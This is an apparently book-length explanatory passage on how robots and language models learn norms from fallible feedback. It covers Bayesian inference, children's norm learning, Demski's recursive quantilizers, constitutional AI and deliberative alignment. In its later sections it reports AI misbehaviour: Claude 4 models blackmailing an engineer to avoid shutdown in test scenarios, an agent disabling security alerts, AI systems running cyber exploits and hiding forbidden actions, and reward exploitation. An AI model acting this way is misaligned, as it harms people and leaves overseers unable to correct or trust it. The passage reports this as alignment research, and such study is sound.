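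The method also requires that none of the recorded experts broke the constraint. If one resident in a hundred crosses in front of the television, the algorithm can't infer that crossing is banned, whereas the Bayesian learner would only become less confident that it is. Real communities contain rule-breakers, so this is a serious limitation for learning norms.

### Habit or norm?

Now suppose the carpet in front of the television is badly rucked, and residents dislike walking on it. They would take the shortcut only 10 per cent of the time even without a rule. Five avoidances then have a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, without the rule, and the calculation becomes

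P(rule | five avoidances) = (0.1 × 0.77) / (0.1 × 0.77 + 0.9 × 0.59) ≈ 0.13.

The robot has watched the same five walks, but its belief has barely moved from 0.1. It would need to see about 105 avoidances in a row to reach 0.97. The result depends on an estimate of what people would do without a rule, which recordings of people going round don't provide. If the robot assumes that 70 per cent of people would not go round without a rule, when the true figure is 10 per cent, it will mistake a habit for a norm. If it makes the opposite error, it will overlook a norm.

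More recordings of the same kind help only slowly, but recordings made in different circumstances can help a lot. The robot could watch residents when the television is off, which would provide a baseline, as the volunteers' walks without an obstacle did. If residents still go round, the carpet is the more likely explanation. If they take the shortcut, the television matters, although they may go round it only out of consideration for the viewers. The robot would then have to find out whether anyone objects when a resident blocks the view.

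An objection is much stronger evidence than a detour. Suppose residents would object to 60 per cent of shortcuts if there were a rule and 2 per cent if there were none. With the rucked carpet, one shortcut followed by an objection raises the probability of a rule from 0.13 to about 0.69, and a second raises it to 0.97. Two objections therefore provide about as much evidence as a hundred detours. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction in *NormGym*, where compliant behaviour narrows down the possible norms and sanctions show directly which moves the community forbids.

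According to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, sanctions provide evidence that a norm exists and give agents a motive to obey it. A robot already motivated to comply needs only the evidence, but one without that motive may need to expect a penalty even if it knows the rule perfectly. Designers can often build the motive in, which is why these experiments could do without sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose adding sanctions and varying the strength of each role to see how much it contributes.

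Some norms carry no sanctions that an observer could learn from. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists questions for research on norm-learning agents, including how to detect a prohibition that isn't enforced and how to distinguish one individual's norms from a society's. The five detours illustrate the second difficulty too, because if Mrs Hall made all of them, they may reveal only her own principles.

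### What children do

Children also have to infer norms from what others do. In studies of how they do this, an adult performs an action with an object, and then a puppet does something different with it. Three-year-olds often protest, with remarks such as "No, it does not go like this!" Protest is better evidence than copying that a child has inferred a norm, because the child is applying the standard to someone else. A child who copies the adult might just like the action or want to please.

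Children are also selective about what they copy and defend. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (Li, Britvan and Tomasello, 2021) reviews evidence that children under two already copy deliberate actions more than accidental ones. They also protest more when a puppet acts differently from an adult if the adult acted deliberately. They switch more readily to a method that several people use than to one person's method. But they may copy to bond with the adult, or because they think a popular method works better.

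To separate these motives, the researchers asked 104 children aged about three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party. Each child chose an item, such as a snack, and then heard someone on a video call endorse one of the less appealing options. Sometimes the speaker said "we always use this kind of snack", and sometimes only that they felt like using it today. Children had two opportunities of each kind to give up their own choice, and did so an average of 0.56 times for what "we" do and 0.37 times for the speaker's preference. Whether the speaker was an adult or a six-year-old made no significant difference, although the study was too small to rule one out.

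The effect is modest, since most children stuck to their own choice even when they heard what "we always" do. It shows only that children distinguish a group's practice from one person's taste, because "We always use this kind of snack" could describe a habit as easily as a norm.

Other studies suggest that children often treat habits, or even single actions, as norms. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) found that three-year-olds inferred a norm without any teaching or words like "should", relying only on social cues in how the adult acted. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt et al., 2016) found that children of this age also enforced norms they had inferred from one action. In another experiment, children between 4 and 13 heard that members of a group commonly listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something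 else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". Adults also infer that what is common is correct, and language models have copied habits that nobody enforced.

Overdetecting norms may still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes children as overimitators, who copy steps even when they know the steps are unnecessary. Chimpanzees tend to skip such steps. One explanation is that a group gains more from having members who reliably pass on its practices than it loses in wasted effort.

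A robot faces a similar trade-off if walking round the television loses it 1 point and breaking a real rule loses it 10. It should go round whenever the probability of a rule exceeds 0.1, so even the belief of 0.13 is enough. With the fixed threshold of 0.95 that some of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents used, the robot would walk past the television even when it was 90 per cent sure that this was forbidden. But a low threshold makes sense only for the robot's own conduct, because a 13 per cent belief doesn't justify scolding a resident for taking the shortcut.

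### Does learning norms need special machinery?

Psychologists disagree about whether children's ability to learn and follow norms comes from mechanisms that evolved for that purpose. Nativists think it does. In an influential model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, one innate mechanism detects signs of a norm and works out its content. Another stores the norm and produces the motivation to obey it and to punish violators. Children learn the specific norms from the people around them. The supporting evidence is that norms exist in every culture and matter a great deal, that children pick them up early without teaching, and that people follow them even when they have nothing to gain.

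In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) replies that none of this requires innate mechanisms for norms. Societies that face similar problems with similar general abilities may develop norms independently. Reading is also important in many societies, but it is too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for it. Early learning would support nativism if children's surroundings contained too little information to learn from, but adults constantly reveal their attitudes in casual remarks and emotional reactions.

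Heyes also counts people's tendency to mistake what is common for what is correct as evidence against the nativists. A mechanism dedicated to norms should respond to approval and disapproval, and frequency alone shouldn't keep distorting its output throughout life. A nativist could answer that seeing too many norms was safer for our ancestors than seeing too few. Heyes objects that this answer evades the problem unless nativists specify the conditions in which it was true and show that people make the mistake in those conditions today.

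Heyes proposes that young children begin with general learning processes that they share with many animals. A child who gives away a toy and gets a hug becomes more likely to give again. Later, conversation and other social learning build an explicit ability to reason about what people expect and what is allowed. Heyes calls this ability a cognitive gadget, a specialised mental skill that people acquire from their culture, as they do reading. If she is right, children learn from others how to think about norms as well as which norms to follow. She cites findings that moral reasoning improves with years of education and with the quality of children's conversations about moral questions. These findings are correlational, however, and children who reason well may also prompt better conversations.

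Heyes suggests that young children protest at the puppet because they find its unfamiliar action unpleasant and have learned that words like "No!" and "must" make other people change what they are doing. To test this, she proposes first rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does, then showing them the adult and the puppet. If general reward learning drives the protest, children should now object when the puppet copies the adult. If they are applying an explicit rule, the rewards should make little difference.

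The tea party result is hard to explain by familiarity alone, because children heard a single endorsement whether it was about the group or the speaker. Heyes could reply that children have learned from experience that agreeing with "we always" earns more approval than agreeing with "I feel like". Alternatively, three-and-a-half-year-olds may already have begun to acquire the gadget.

One objection to gadgets is that if thinking about norms helped people survive, natural selection should have favoured genes that made it easier to acquire, until it became innate. Heyes answers with research on fear of snakes, a standard example of learning that evolution has supposedly prepared. Snakes attract attention more readily than flowers, but people seem to learn about both by the same process. Evolution may have changed what people notice without building a new way of learning. Selection therefore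 needn't produce a special way of learning, though it may still have done so for norms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a pluralist view, on which people mix general and specialised processes differently on different occasions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents also combine the two. Bayes' rule is a general method of learning, but the designers supplied the candidate rules and the assumption that everyone shares them. Their work shows how much a general method can do with specialised starting points, but doesn't explain where a child would get them. For machines, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could supply probabilities for candidate norms before the agent has observed anyone. A care-home robot might then start with a reasonable guess that people don't like anyone standing in front of the television.

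## Training when the feedback itself may be wrong

In the examples so far, the care-home robot has had to work out which rule an objection points to, but never to consider that the objection might be a mistake. Human raters misread situations, get tired and contradict their earlier ratings. Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) sets out a research agenda for training a system that can't fully trust any rating, rule or example. Demski was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI. The agenda is theoretical. It lists requirements and describes two attempted designs, both of which Demski judged inadequate.

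### Correct usage and common usage

Demski's main example is language. People often write "there" for "their", and most of them would call it a mistake if someone pointed it out. A system that learns to imitate human text learns the mistakes too. Common usage is strong evidence of correct usage, but it doesn't make usage correct. Nearly everyone learns the language even though the other evidence is also imperfect. Competent speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is right, but they sometimes get it wrong, and the grammatical rules that people can state never seem to cover every case.

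For this reason Demski doesn't want to train a system purely by imitation. He also doesn't treat norms as a utility function, a single scale of value that a system could recover from people's behaviour and then maximise. Norms come out of complicated negotiations between people, and there may be no set of values that they maximise.

A learner that aims at correct usage could become better than its teachers. People recognise good writing more reliably than they produce it, so their judgments can set a higher standard than their own text does. A learner that spelled perfectly or argued unusually clearly would write better than humans by human standards.

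Jérémy (2021), who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman in the style of academic peer review, objects that language as a whole has no single correct usage. Newspapers and novels treat facts differently, and readers of different genres want different things. Better-than-human performance would then mean doing better than people at many tasks, each with its own norms, rather than approaching one ideal. This is a good objection to the example, but it only slightly weakens the agenda, because a robot learning the rules of one care home doesn't need an ideal that holds for every home.

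### What the learner would have to do

Demski's basic requirement is that the system can learn even though any one piece of feedback may be wrong. It helps if people can say how sure they are. Suppose a carer thinks the robot probably broke a rule by moving a resident's walking frame. She could tell it to set the probability of a violation to 0.9, which is called a Jeffrey update. Or she could report only the strength of her evidence by telling it to multiply the odds of a violation by 9. A robot that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.9 either way. But if the robot already had good reason to put the probability at 0.1, the Jeffrey update still raises it to 0.9, while the second method raises it only to 0.5. Demski prefers the second method because the carer doesn't have to decide what the robot should conclude overall.

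Both methods still assume that the feedback has a fixed meaning. Demski also wants the system to be able to reinterpret feedback later. For example, when people call something "weird", they often mean unusual, but sometimes they mean bad. If a rater is less reliable just before lunch, the system should be able to detect this and discount those ratings. It should also keep what it learned from old labels when the categories change. If "fruit" and "vegetable" turn out to be a poor way to divide up food, the labels still contain information about the food.

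If the meaning of feedback can change, engineers can't write down a final loss function. They could specify the values directly, but anything they write will have gaps. They could have the system learn the values, but then they must specify how it should learn them. They could have it learn that too, but the same problem would recur, much as each rule in Brandom's regress needs another rule for applying it. Demski thinks each step gains something, so he wants the system to keep learning at every level, without engineers providing a function at any level that they would be happy to see maximised.

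People can comment on only a few of these levels, so lessons from one level have to carry over to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations helps a system learn both what residents want and how to interpret them. Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) adds that sharing lessons between levels is essential, because a system that remains very unsure how to learn can learn almost nothing at the lower levels.

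Finally, Demski wants people to be able to correct how the system thinks as well as what it does. A robot that waits in line only because it expects a scolding has done the right thing for a reason its designers may not want. In principle, a Bayesian learner can accept feedback about this, since someone can tell it that a hypothesis is bad, but the feedback doesn't generalise to similar hypotheses. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.2 to "wait if someone may scold you", 0.2 to "wait if someone may scold you or a camera is on", and 0.6 to "wait your turn". If an engineer rules out the scolding hypothesis, the remaining probabilities must still add up to 1, so the camera hypothesis rises to 0.25 even though it is similar to the one the engineer rejected.

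Demski requires that feedback can reach every part of the system that adapts, including the parts that process feedback. This is because if a separate overseer learned which kinds of hypothesis are bad, its reasoning might be just as bad, and nobody could correct it.

### A correction that turns out to be mistaken

Suppose the robot helps Mr Osei into the window armchair that the residents wrongly think is Mrs Hall's. Nina, a carer, shares their mistake and marks the robot's action as wrong a few minutes before lunch. A month later she learns of the mistake from the admissions book, withdraws the correction and explains why. By then she has rated twenty other actions in the same rushed minutes before lunch.

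If engineers have built Nina's correction into a fixed reward function, the robot loses, say, 3 points whenever it helps Mr Osei into the chair. The penalty remains after she withdraws the correction, until the engineers write a new function. But a fixed function isn't always worse. If the engineers had written the seating rule in correctly beforehand, Nina's mistake couldn't have damaged it.

A learner that is uncertain about the reward might start with two candidate reward functions, one that permits Mr Osei to have the chair and one that doesn't, and give each a probability of 0.5. Suppose it assumes that staff ratings are right 90 per cent of the time. Nina's correction then lowers the probability that he may have the chair to 0.1. If the learner treats her withdrawal as another rating of the same quality, the probability returns to 0.5, but the learner has learned nothing from the explanation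 and still assumes that her twenty other ratings are 90 per cent reliable.

The designers can improve the learner by making it uncertain about the reliability of ratings too. It might then infer that ratings given just before lunch are right only 60 per cent of the time, so a negative rating from those minutes would lower a probability of 0.5 only to 0.4, rather than 0.1. However, it can infer this only if the designers included the time of day in the model, and they have still fixed how it estimates reliability. *Four Motivations* argues more generally that uncertainty about values is a sensible response to a flawed objective but may leave the same problem one level up.

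Demski's learner would treat the correction and the withdrawal as things Nina said, whose meaning it can revise. Her explanation shows that she applied the right rule to the wrong dates. She objected because she thought the chair belonged to whoever had lived there longest, so her mistaken correction is evidence for the correct norm. The learner could then check her twenty other ratings for the same mistake. If she told it that it gives too much weight to hurried remarks, it could also change how it judges ratings in general.

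A learner with an uncertain reward could draw the same conclusions if it had a sufficiently detailed model of Nina. But its designers would have to supply the model's basic form in advance, and Demski wants people to be able to correct that form too.

### Acting on a score without trusting it

To build such a learner, Demski needed a component that uses a score without relying on it completely. He chose the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, had proposed and which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, such as how likely a human would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks at random from what is left:

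*Q*(*a*) = γ(*a*) / *q* if *a* is in the top fraction *q*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose engineers score tea deliveries by speed alone. In one delivery in a thousand, human carers run through the common room with boiling water, which is the fastest method. A robot that maximises the score runs every time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the fastest 10 per cent of the carers' deliveries runs 0.001 / 0.1, or 1 per cent, of the time, and otherwise chooses a fast method that carers use more often. If it picks from the top 1 per cent, it runs 10 per cent of the time, and if it picks from the top 0.1 per cent, it always runs.

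No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution. For any measure of harm that is never negative, expected harm can therefore rise by at most the same factor, which is 10 for the top 10 per cent and 100 for the top 1 per cent. The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful. *When to use quantilization* shows that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same limit on how much likelier any action may become. Quantilizing therefore suits designers who suspect errors in the score but can't locate them, and who trust the base distribution.

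That trust has to be justified, because the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For example, suppose that running harms someone only if it happens on three deliveries in a row, and that each delivery is an independent choice. If human carers run on one delivery in a thousand, the chance of harm over three deliveries is one in a billion. A quantilizer using the top 10 per cent runs ten times as often, which makes the harm a thousand times more likely, at one in a million.

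### Quantilizers that choose their own scores

People may get both the score and the base distribution wrong, so Demski proposed learning them by quantilization too. In the 2020 design, each candidate is a program that contains an answer to the task, a value function for scoring other candidates, a safe distribution to draw candidates from, and a setting for how hard to optimise. The procedure draws three candidates at random, takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the setting from the third, and quantilizes with them to produce a new candidate. It repeats this until the mix of candidates stops changing.

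The same population of candidates thus supplies the scores, the scores for judging scores, and so on without limit. Feedback about any level is evidence for or against candidates in that population, so it can affect every other level. Demski intended this to show that his requirements were not impossible to meet together.

He judged that the design failed in two ways. First, engineers had to translate each piece of feedback into a change in the candidates' probabilities. This translation never changed, so Nina's correction would have kept its original meaning even after the system had learned to understand carers better. Second, bad candidates in the starting population could select successors that looked harmless but contained subtle flaws, and then disappear from the final mix, so feedback on that mix couldn't reach them.

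Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) revised the design so that the candidates are question-answering systems and all human feedback goes into one pool. People supply a starting safe distribution and a starting value function that interprets the feedback literally. Each later round draws two systems, asks one how to score candidates and the other for a safe distribution, and quantilizes again. Later value functions reinterpret the whole pool and can use context and comments in ordinary language. Ideally, the process restarts whenever people add feedback.

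Demski wanted this to combine two aims that are in tension. The system should never become able to ignore people, so the first round takes every piece of feedback at face value. It should also be free to reinterpret what they said, so later rounds may read the feedback differently. In the armchair case, the first round counts Nina's original mark against any system that would help Mr Osei. Later rounds can use her explanation if the first round hasn't already eliminated the systems that could understand it.

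Restarting after every comment would take far too much computation. Demski reduces the computation by borrowing from iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's scheme in which a fast network learns to imitate a slower process and then helps run an improved version of it. In Demski's version, the network learns to imitate the result of each round. But without restarts, a partly trained system could start ignoring people's feedback on important matters where it is highly confident that they are wrong.

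Repetition also weakens the guarantee that made quantilizers attractive. If the base distribution has a probability *c* of producing a catastrophe, one round raises it to at most *c*/*q*. If *c* is 0.001, *q* is 0.1, and each round's output becomes the next base distribution, the limit is 1 per cent after one round, 10 per cent after two, and 100 per cent after three, which is no guarantee at all. Demski hoped that each round would get so much better at recognising catastrophes that the risks would shrink quickly and add up to very little, but had no argument that the improvement would be large enough.

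A random draw may also pick a poor value function, which then selects poor successors. Demski suggested in the comments that each round should try only small changes to the existing system, and stop unless the new version is clearly better and less likely to cause a catastrophe. Earlier versions of the system would have to estimate that likelihood, so a single bad estimate could defeat the safeguard. By the end of 2020, Demski had begun to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

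### Endless levels and a fixed start

In his review, Jérémy finds none of the agenda's ways of handling the levels satisfying, although he accepts that a research agenda may leave its problems open. Having the system learn what feedback really means restates the problem, because it must learn this from other feedback that may also be wrong. Merging all the levels into one learner works only if the useful information in them is finite. A learner that judges its own reasoning depends heavily on where it starts, so two such learners might reach different conclusions about the same norms.

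A critic summarising the agenda for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels. Demski replied that the system only has to be able to use such feedback, and that where there is none it can extend lessons from lower levels. The critic then asked whether five levels would be enough if people couldn't comment on a sixth. Demski answered that people might fail at the sixth level only because they can't keep so many levels in mind. In that case, he said, the system should reason as if it had the feedback they would have given with a better memory, provided they agree that a better memory would make them better judges. This answer clarifies his goal, but it relies on the system's guess about what people would have said.

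The critic proposed instead choosing a method of interpretation that is good enough and replacing it when it starts to fail. Many researchers interpret people's choices with the exponential formula that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents use, which assumes that people are more likely to take better actions. Demski objected that this formula always treats the most common action as the best. If 60 per cent of carers lift residents in a way they consider unsafe, a learner with enough data will conclude that carers value the unsafe way. The critic agreed that the formula would eventually fail, but expected engineers to notice and update it as systems became more capable.

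The critic also pointed out that a simple training method can produce a system that interprets people in a sophisticated way. Language models trained on simple comparisons, for example, can often interpret badly worded requests correctly. But they do this with the requests they receive in use, which doesn't show that the training procedure detected which of its comparisons were mistaken.

The critic argued that if the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can make the system misread everything later, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see how the system could get better at interpreting feedback over time. Demski replied that restarting avoids this dilemma, because each restart uses all the feedback so far and each round within it interprets that feedback better. The critic wasn't persuaded, and neither of them pursued the point. Restarting does remove the dependence on order, but the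 result still depends on the starting value function and safe distribution, which people choose. Demski wrote that the safe distribution must already be good enough for later rounds to improve on it.

Another commenter proposed starting from the assumption that people are trying to communicate. In the word game Codenames, a player who hears the clue "blue" can infer that it means "sky" and "sapphire", because someone who meant "sky" and "water" would have said something like "weather". A system could interpret feedback this way, and even treat its own source code as a message whose author may have made an error. Demski thought this captured something his own design lacked, but worried that it would build in one model of communication that the system could never get beyond. The commenter largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory showing that the system could get beyond that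 model.

There was also no workable algorithm. Even the 2020 design could learn only by building a huge tree of quantilizers and running it many times. In the comments on *Four Motivations*, Demski described a more basic difficulty. Hypotheses in such a system also include claims about how to evaluate hypotheses, so the system's confidence in one can depend on its confidence in that same hypothesis. A new observation changes some probabilities directly, and those changes affect how the system uses the hypotheses to evaluate one another, which changes the probabilities again. Demski said it was quite unclear how this should work.

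The later posts in his series *Pointing at Normativity* approach the problem in other ways. One argues that a trainer needs "complete" feedback, meaning the ability to directly make any correction to the system's hypotheses. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't offer this. For example, a system might hypothesize that good conduct is whatever people will reward. That hypothesis correctly predicts every reward, including those people give by mistake or because the system has deceived them, so no reward can count against it.

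Demski illustrates the alternative with logical induction, a method in which many small programs bet on statements and the resulting prices serve as the system's beliefs. A trainer who can add any program to this market can remove a bad hypothesis's influence by adding a program that cancels out its bets. Demski considers this ability necessary but not sufficient for safety, because the trainer still has to find the bad hypotheses and the system has to learn not to trust feedback it would get by manipulating people.

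One reader asked for the mathematics, and Demski agreed that the idea deserved a better explanation. Another warned that editing a system is risky when its ordinary training works against the edit, because the training may undo the edit's effect. For example, a trainer could remove the hypothesis that good conduct is whatever people reward. But if the system still learns from rewards, every accurate prediction of a reward will favour a similar hypothesis.

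## Training language models on written norms and reasons

Demski's agenda never produced a workable algorithm, but developers of language models still have to train on fallible feedback. Suppose the care home puts a chat assistant on a tablet in the common room. A company trained the assistant's language model elsewhere, using other people's judgements and the company's own written rules. Whether the assistant respects the home's norms depends partly on which norms that training included and in what form.

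### What pooled ratings leave out

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers often fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. They use the formula given earlier for video clips, which is called the Bradley–Terry model. If raters pick answer A over answer B with probability *P*, the formula gives A a lead of

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

Suppose half the raters come from home A, where residents insist on surnames, and half from home B, where they insist on first names. Residents of both homes also object to staff calling them "dear", but less than to the wrong kind of name. Raters aren't always consistent, so those from home A choose "Mrs Hall" over "dear" 60 per cent of the time and "dear" over "Joan" 95 per cent of the time. For raters from home B, the percentages are the same with the two names swapped.

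In the pooled ratings the two names tie, and "dear" beats each of them (40 + 95) / 2 = 67.5 per cent of the time. The reward model therefore gives "dear" a lead of ln(67.5 / 32.5), or about 0.73. Reinforcement learning magnifies that lead. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting probabilities π₀, with a strength β, and the best policy under that penalty is

π(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) · *e*^(*r*(*a*)/β).

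With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "dear" over either name by about 1,500. The assistant will call nearly everyone "dear", which both homes forbid. The reward model reproduces every pooled percentage exactly, so it is not in error.

Telling the reward model which home each rater lives in would fix this case, but a similar failure can occur within a single home. Suppose Mr Osei asks the assistant why Mrs Hall missed tea. Of 100 residents, 70 prefer the answer that she is at a hospital appointment, because they like to know. All 100 would object if the assistant revealed their own appointments, and would back anyone who complained. The indiscreet answer still scores ln(70 / 30), or 0.85 points, higher, even though all the residents enforce a rule against it.

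### Written principles and AI judges

In 2022 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method called constitutional AI, which replaces many human comparisons with written principles. The model first answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The trained model then produces two answers to each request, and a language model acting as a judge estimates the probability that one fits a principle better than the other. Developers train a reward model on these probabilities, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

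Given the principle "don't reveal one resident's health to another", the judge might favour the discreet answer about Mrs Hall with a probability of 0.95. That puts the discreet answer ahead by ln 19, or 2.9 points, whereas the residents' ratings put it behind. A written principle can therefore convey a norm that people's immediate choices don't show. But during reinforcement learning only the judge is given the principle, and the model being trained receives a score. If the judge treats "she's out this morning" as revealing nothing about health, the model learns that interpretation of the principle.

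Principles can also conflict. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants advice on charging different prices in regions with different incomes, where effective business advice can conflict with social equity. If the written specification doesn't settle such a conflict, the training signal becomes mixed, and models resolve it in different ways. Broad principles make this more likely because they leave more to interpretation, but they also cover more cases. For Claude's character, Anthropic chose broad traits where possible, such as trying to see things from many perspectives, rather than narrow opinions.

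A grading rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria. If criterion *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and the judge gives an answer a mark *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, the reward is

*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

A rubric for the question about Mrs Hall might give 5 points for keeping her appointment private, 3 for offering to pass on a message and 2 for warmth. An answer that reveals the appointment but is warm and offers to pass on a message scores 0.5, and so does a curt refusal. Raising the points for privacy from 5 to 20 changes these scores to 0.2 and 0.8. People who know the home can inspect and dispute a rubric more easily than a reward model's parameters, but somebody has to decide how much each norm counts against the others.

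### Written rules in the model's reasoning

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, trains reasoning models to use written rules in the intermediate steps they write before answering. Developers first give the model a request and the relevant part of a safety specification, and the model writes reasoning that refers to the specification, followed by an answer. A judge with access to the same part of the specification selects the good examples. The developers then remove the specification from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so the model has to learn what the rules say and when they apply.

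The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, where a judge that has the specification scores the model's answers. The judge isn't given the model's reasoning, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to write misleading reasoning. The specification therefore affects the model both through the text it has learned to recall and through the scores. The next section considers what happens when a policy trained on rewards treats that text as just another input.

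A model that can recall a rule still has to apply it, as in Brandom's regress. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* recounts a case in which a user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover notifications from a monitoring system and disabled security alerts. Almost any colleague would have rejected this interpretation, although it fitted the words of the explicit instruction.

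As models improve, their written reasoning may also reveal less about how they reached their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model could cite a rule that had little influence on its answer, or follow one it never mentions.

### Teaching the reasons

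In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining norms works better than demonstrating compliance. They did so because Claude 4 models, when placed in fictional workplace scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, but in the scenarios they acted on their own and used tools such as email. The researchers concluded that safety training had not adequately covered such situations, and that the models instead drew on what they had learned about AI characters from the internet and fiction.

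Their main test averaged results from three kinds of scenario that tempt a model to misbehave: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs. The researchers then generated similar scenarios and trained it on about 10,000 transcripts, some 30 million tokens (short pieces of text), in which the assistant always resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. Choosing the transcripts with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training worked even worse, probably because that model was a poor measure of conduct in such situations.

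The researchers next added an instruction while generating the transcripts and removed it before training. The most effective instruction told the assistant to admit uncertainty, stay within established norms, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the decision to humans. The assistant again resisted every temptation, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, or to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

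Then they changed the situation as well. In the "difficult advice" set, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around an oversight rule for a reasonable purpose, and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice had the same effect as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test. The resulting model also scored best overall on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

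This is fairly good evidence that the way a model learns a norm affects whether the norm carries over to new cases. All the transcripts modelled on the test showed acceptable conduct, so the difference between 15 and 3 per cent can't come from the actions alone. Nor can it come from the number of transcripts, because a check with equal numbers gave similar results. It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference, because the added instruction also changed the assistant's attitude to rules and to human authority.

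Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of runs, close to the original model's 22 per cent. Rewriting could have improved the reasons, the recommendations or both, so it is also unclear here which of them made the difference.

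Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents written like the ordinary text that models first learn from, rather than as chat transcripts. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories were about difficult but ordinary conversations. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the documents didn't describe the test. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

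Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material in question-and-answer form. The researchers suspect that models acquire most of their knowledge from documents, and that answering questions about unfamiliar material may teach a model to make things up. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they were doing more than reciting it. However, the models, like Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Similarly, a care-home robot could describe the residents' queue accurately without applying the rule to itself.

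### How far the training carries over

Later in 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also works at Anthropic and could consider more recent failures, in which Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's judgement is about current training in general, so it doesn't contradict the finding that one method generalizes better than another, but it is a reason not to assume that good results in three kinds of fictional scenario will hold for a stronger model doing real work. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about larger scales and don't expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting flaws in its rewards.

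OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a mostly unsuccessful experiment in training a model on documents about AI behavior. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third on neither set. All three copies then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

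On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the two sets of documents made no consistent difference, and on one test the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better. The exception was blackmail, where the copy trained on good examples did better than the copy trained on bad ones, and both did better than the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the issue more salient to a model.

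The two companies' results aren't directly comparable. OpenAI used fictional choices between a right and a wrong action, while Kutasov and colleagues also used documents explaining one specific constitution, then trained on chat. An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, suggests that this later training matters. They trained models on documents about a written specification, then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents described.

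That finding is relevant to the pupil who continues "+2" with 1004. Documents that explain the rule appear to change a learner's inductive biases, which gives developers some control over how it generalizes from examples. The documents may have little effect unless suitable examples follow them.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose a reason why stories could matter. A language model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, stories about decent AIs make it easier for later training to draw out a decent assistant. This fits another observation by Kutasov and colleagues, that Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

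Training aimed at known tests can sometimes transfer well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery, and optimise for several safety tests at once. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents hadn't optimised for and in audits over several turns of conversation. They worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents were free to choose their methods and data, so the results don't show that simply copying a test works. They suggest that a varied set of targets is harder to satisfy with a narrow fix.

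### Standards that fit a role

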